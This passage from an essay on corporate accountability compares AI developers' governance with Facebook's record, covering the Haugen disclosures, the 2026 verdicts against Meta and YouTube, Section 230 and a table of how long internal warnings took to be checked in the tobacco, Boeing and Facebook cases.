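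The 2019 order gives regulators a useful precedent for limiting a founder's control over one subject without taking away his votes. However, it covers only privacy, and Facebook's next scandal was not about privacy.

### Frances Haugen and the 2026 verdicts

Researchers at Facebook studied how Instagram, which the company owns, affected teenagers. In a 2019 internal presentation, they reported that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, and testified in the Senate that October.

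Facebook objected that the press had misrepresented the research. It said the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the studies were small. It also noted that on most of the subjects the researchers asked about, more struggling teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These objections were reasonable, but outsiders could assess them only because Haugen had released the documents.

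In September 2025, former Meta employees told the Senate that the company's lawyers had responded to the leak by restricting research into harm to children in virtual reality, to avoid creating damaging evidence. Meta denied suppressing research. An AI company has the same incentive to restrict research, because a safety team that looks for problems creates documents that a court can later demand.

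Congress passed no major law in response to Haugen, and juries were the first to impose a large penalty over harm to young users. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect them from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Her suit accused the companies of failing to warn users of the risks, according to *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026).

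The Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta had to pay 70%, or $4.2 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. But Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) noted that the companies faced thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, which suggests that it took the legal risk seriously.

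Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Meta's point about causes is strong, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does on average. The jury had to decide only one woman's case, so its verdict doesn't settle that debate.

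The lawsuits mattered partly because the plaintiffs challenged the design of the apps, such as features that keep children scrolling, instead of users' posts. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reported that some observers saw signs that the courts were preparing to reshape the industry.

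### Mission and founder control under market pressure

When Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, she compared the company to Facebook. She pointed out that Facebook had promised people control of their data and a vote on its policies, then gone back on those promises as it grew. The NDTV column on Anthropic's seven founders compared their control with Zuckerberg's at Facebook. It argued that after Facebook went public in 2012, he used the mission of "connecting people" to justify changes that kept people scrolling and spread divisive posts.

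Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's votes throughout, so investors couldn't have forced these changes on him. This weakens the argument that founder control protects a mission from the market. A founder can still want growth for its own sake, and needs a high share price to attract staff and make acquisitions. But Zuckerberg's control did sometimes let him accept lower usage. In early 2018, he said Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day by showing fewer viral videos. A related change that year was meant to promote posts from friends and family, but internal documents that Haugen released show that Facebook's own researchers later found it rewarded outrage. Good intentions and founder control weren't enough to prevent this while nobody outside the company could see the research.

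Facebook seems the closest of the three comparisons. Meta is also an AI developer, and state attorneys general are using similar consumer laws against OpenAI. Chatbot cases may be easier to prove in one respect, because the company usually has a transcript of what its product wrote to the user. Section 230 may also offer less protection, since the company's own model wrote the words, though courts haven't settled this. Facebook had nothing like Anthropic's trust, but the trust's value depends on whether its trustees see research like the studies Haugen released.

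### Which checks worked, and how late

The table measures the time from the first known internal warning to the event that exposed the problem or stopped the harm. For tobacco, it starts with the 1953 executives' meeting. Starting with the 1961 Philip Morris memo would give 37 years instead of 45.

| Case | First internal warning | Check that worked | Years later | Do AI companies face an equivalent in December 2026? |
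|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953 | Lawsuits that forced the release of internal documents, 1998 | 45 | Partly. Courts can order AI companies to hand over records, but the state cases against OpenAI are at an early stage. |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2012 | Regulators, led by China's, grounded the plane after two crashes, 2019 | 7 | Only in part. The EU can order a model off its market but isn't publicly known to have done so, and no US agency approves models before release. |
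| Facebook, users' data | 2015 | A whistleblower and the press, 2018, then an FTC order, 2019 | 3 to 4 | Partly. Reporters have exposed some practices, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic but has announced no safety order against either. |
| Facebook, teenagers | 2019 | Haugen's disclosures, 2021, then jury verdicts, 2026 | 2 to 7 | Partly. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to officials, but not those who go to the press, and suits over harm to ChatGPT's users are pending. |
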